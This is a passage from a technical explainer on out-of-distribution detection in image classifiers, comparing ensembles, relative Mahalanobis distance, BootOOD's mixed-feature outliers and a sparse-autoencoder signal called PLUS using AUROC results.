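Multiplying the features by a large number c multiplies m by c and v by c², and the two effects largely cancel. With m = 4 and v = 4, the probability rises from 0.92 to at most 0.96 as c grows, whereas a single network's probability rises from 0.98 towards 1. This protection weakens with more data, as Li and colleagues would predict. With a hundred times as much data, v falls to about 0.04 and the limit rises above 0.9999.

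An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training and for each prediction by the number of networks. Dropout, a substitute that needs less compute, had mixed results in Jaeger and colleagues' tests.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Some remedies leave the network alone and look for a better signal in its features. Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including many that have nothing to do with the classes. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Their relative distance is

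R(x) = min over k of M(k, x) − M(0, x),

where M(k, x) is the squared distance to class k and M(0, x) is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, without regard to class. Directions in which the classes don't differ contribute about equally to both terms and cancel.

For example, an oddly lit dog might have a class distance of 30 and an overall distance of 27, because most of its deviation comes from the lighting. A fox might have a class distance of 14 and an overall distance of 5. The class distance alone ranks the dog as more unusual, but subtracting the overall distance gives relative distances of 3 for the dog and 9 for the fox, which reverses the ranking.

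This example suggests that the correction could also help with changes of appearance, provided the training pictures vary in the same way. The results below don't test that, because all the known inputs are ordinary ImageNet photographs. The results are from *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026), which used OpenOOD's near and far groups. Swin-T is another vision transformer.

| Network | MSP, near | Mahalanobis, near | Relative, near | MSP, far | Mahalanobis, far | Relative, far |
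|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 55.4% | 76.7% | 85.2% | 74.1% | 86.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| Swin-T | 76.8% | 75.2% | 78.2% | 86.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The correction adds 21 points on near classes for the ResNet-50, but this only brings the distance level with MSP. It adds 1 to 3 points on the transformers, where the ordinary distance already worked fairly well. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet-OOD, where the relative distance helped ResNets but made little difference or did harm on vision transformers.

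They also found a likely reason why the ordinary distance does so badly on a ResNet-50. As they gradually replaced the measured spread of the features with an equal spread in every direction, the model described the training features less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Describing known features more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily help to find new classes.

The relative distance doesn't always beat MSP. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report near scores of 82.6% for the relative distance and 83.3% for MSP.

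### Artificial outliers made from known features

BootOOD, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, imitates outlier exposure without outlier pictures. It first trains a classifier until the features of each class gather tightly around an average, with the averages evenly spread and equally long. It then mixes the features of two pictures from different classes:

h(mix) = λ h(i) + (1 − λ) h(j), with λ between 0 and 1.

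If the class averages have length m and the angle between them is θ, a mixture of two averages has a squared length of

m² [1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 − cos θ)].

With ten evenly spread classes, cos θ is −1/9, so an equal mixture of two class averages is only two thirds as long as either average. A small extra module trains the network to place these mixtures closer to the centre than real images from known classes. Another loss term keeps the mixtures from lining up with any class's weight vector. The module is needed only in training, so prediction takes no more computation than before.

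On CIFAR-10, BootOOD raised near-OOD AUROC from MSP's 87.7% to 92.4% and far-OOD AUROC from 91.0% to 96.3%, with almost no change in accuracy. These gains reflect a change in both the network and the score, because BootOOD's results use the length of the feature vector instead of MSP. With MSP on the same BootOOD network, near-OOD AUROC was 89.2%.

Feature length did not work as well on other data. On CIFAR-100 its near AUROC was 43.1%, below chance, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow overlap in feature length that Wang and colleagues report between known and unfamiliar inputs. They instead used entropy for CIFAR-100, which gave 83.1%, and MSP for ImageNet-200. They say they chose each score on validation data from known classes, but such data can't be used to measure how well a score rejects inputs from new classes.

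ImageNet-200 gives the clearest comparison because both methods use MSP there. BootOOD gained 0.8 points on near classes (84.2% against 83.3%, with the gain calculated before rounding) and lost 0.8 on far ones. The gain is small given the longer training procedure. Wang and colleagues did not test altered pictures of known classes. Mixtures of known features may imitate a new class fairly well, but a sketch of a known class with weak features could also fall near the centre.

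### A closer look at the predicted class

If a network labels a fox "dog", the fox must have many of the features typical of dogs. Shin and Kim therefore check whether it has those features in the amounts usual for dogs. They intend their signal, PLUS, to be added to an existing score.

They first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each picture's feature vector from a few directions in a large set (here, at most 32 of 6,144). For each class, they keep the 16 directions that are most active on average in its training pictures. At test time, they use only the predicted class's 16 directions to measure how far the input lies from the class average, relative to the class's spread.

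Suppose dogs have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.2 in another. A fox that differs from the average dog by 1 in both directions has a squared distance of 1² + 5² = 26. If the detector assumed a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, the squared distance would be only 2.

With z for this distance, and both scores converted to standard deviations among correctly classified known pictures, the combined score is

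familiarity = existing score − 0.5 × z.

Shin and Kim set the weight to 0.5 in advance for all networks. Each cell in the table gives AUROC before and after adding the signal.

| Network | Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MSP | 76.0% → 79.3% | 85.2% → 89.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Max logit | 76.5% → 80.9% | 89.6% → 93.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Relative Mahalanobis | 76.7% → 80.5% | 86.2% → 91.7% |
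| ViT-B/16 | MSP | 73.5% → 78.1% | 86.0% → 88.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Max logit | 68.3% → 75.7% | 83.5% → 87.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Relative Mahalanobis | 80.0% → 81.5% | 92.6% → 92.4% |

The signal improved average AUROC on near-distribution sets for all 18 detectors on all seven networks. Results on individual far-distribution sets improved in 321 of 378 cases and never fell by more than about 1.8 points. Most of the losses were on Textures, perhaps because a picture of a surface contains little that would deviate from the predicted class along that class's typical directions.

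Adding two scores does not reliably help. When Li and colleagues added MSP to Mahalanobis distance, the sum helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Shin and Kim therefore checked whether another existing detector would do as well as their signal. On each network, their signal gave a larger average gain on near classes, and it also improved all 714 combinations of two existing detectors they tried.

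The choice of directions and the separate spread for each class both matter. Shin and Kim tested each by adding the signal to a version of Mahalanobis distance that first scales all feature vectors to the same length. Sixteen random directions gave no gain on near classes over that version alone, and a spread shared by all classes gave almost none on the ResNet-50. The sparse autoencoder is less essential, because on the two main transformers the directions in which each class varies most, found by principal component analysis, worked slightly better than the autoencoder's.

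The signal takes little compute. Training the autoencoder on stored features took under ten minutes on one graphics card, and computing the signal adds at most 0.2% to the time of a typical prediction. But the highest near AUROC on the three main networks was 81.6%, and by the rough bell-curve conversion used earlier, a detector with that score still accepts about 65% of near inputs.

Shin and Kim's main experiments contain no altered pictures of known classes, and the signal could make detectors less likely to accept them. A pencil sketch of a dog lacks fur texture and colour, so if some of the 16 typical dog directions respond to those features, the sketch will lie far from the average dog and lose familiarity as the fox does. Adding the signal to the detectors in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test would be an easy way to check whether this happens often.
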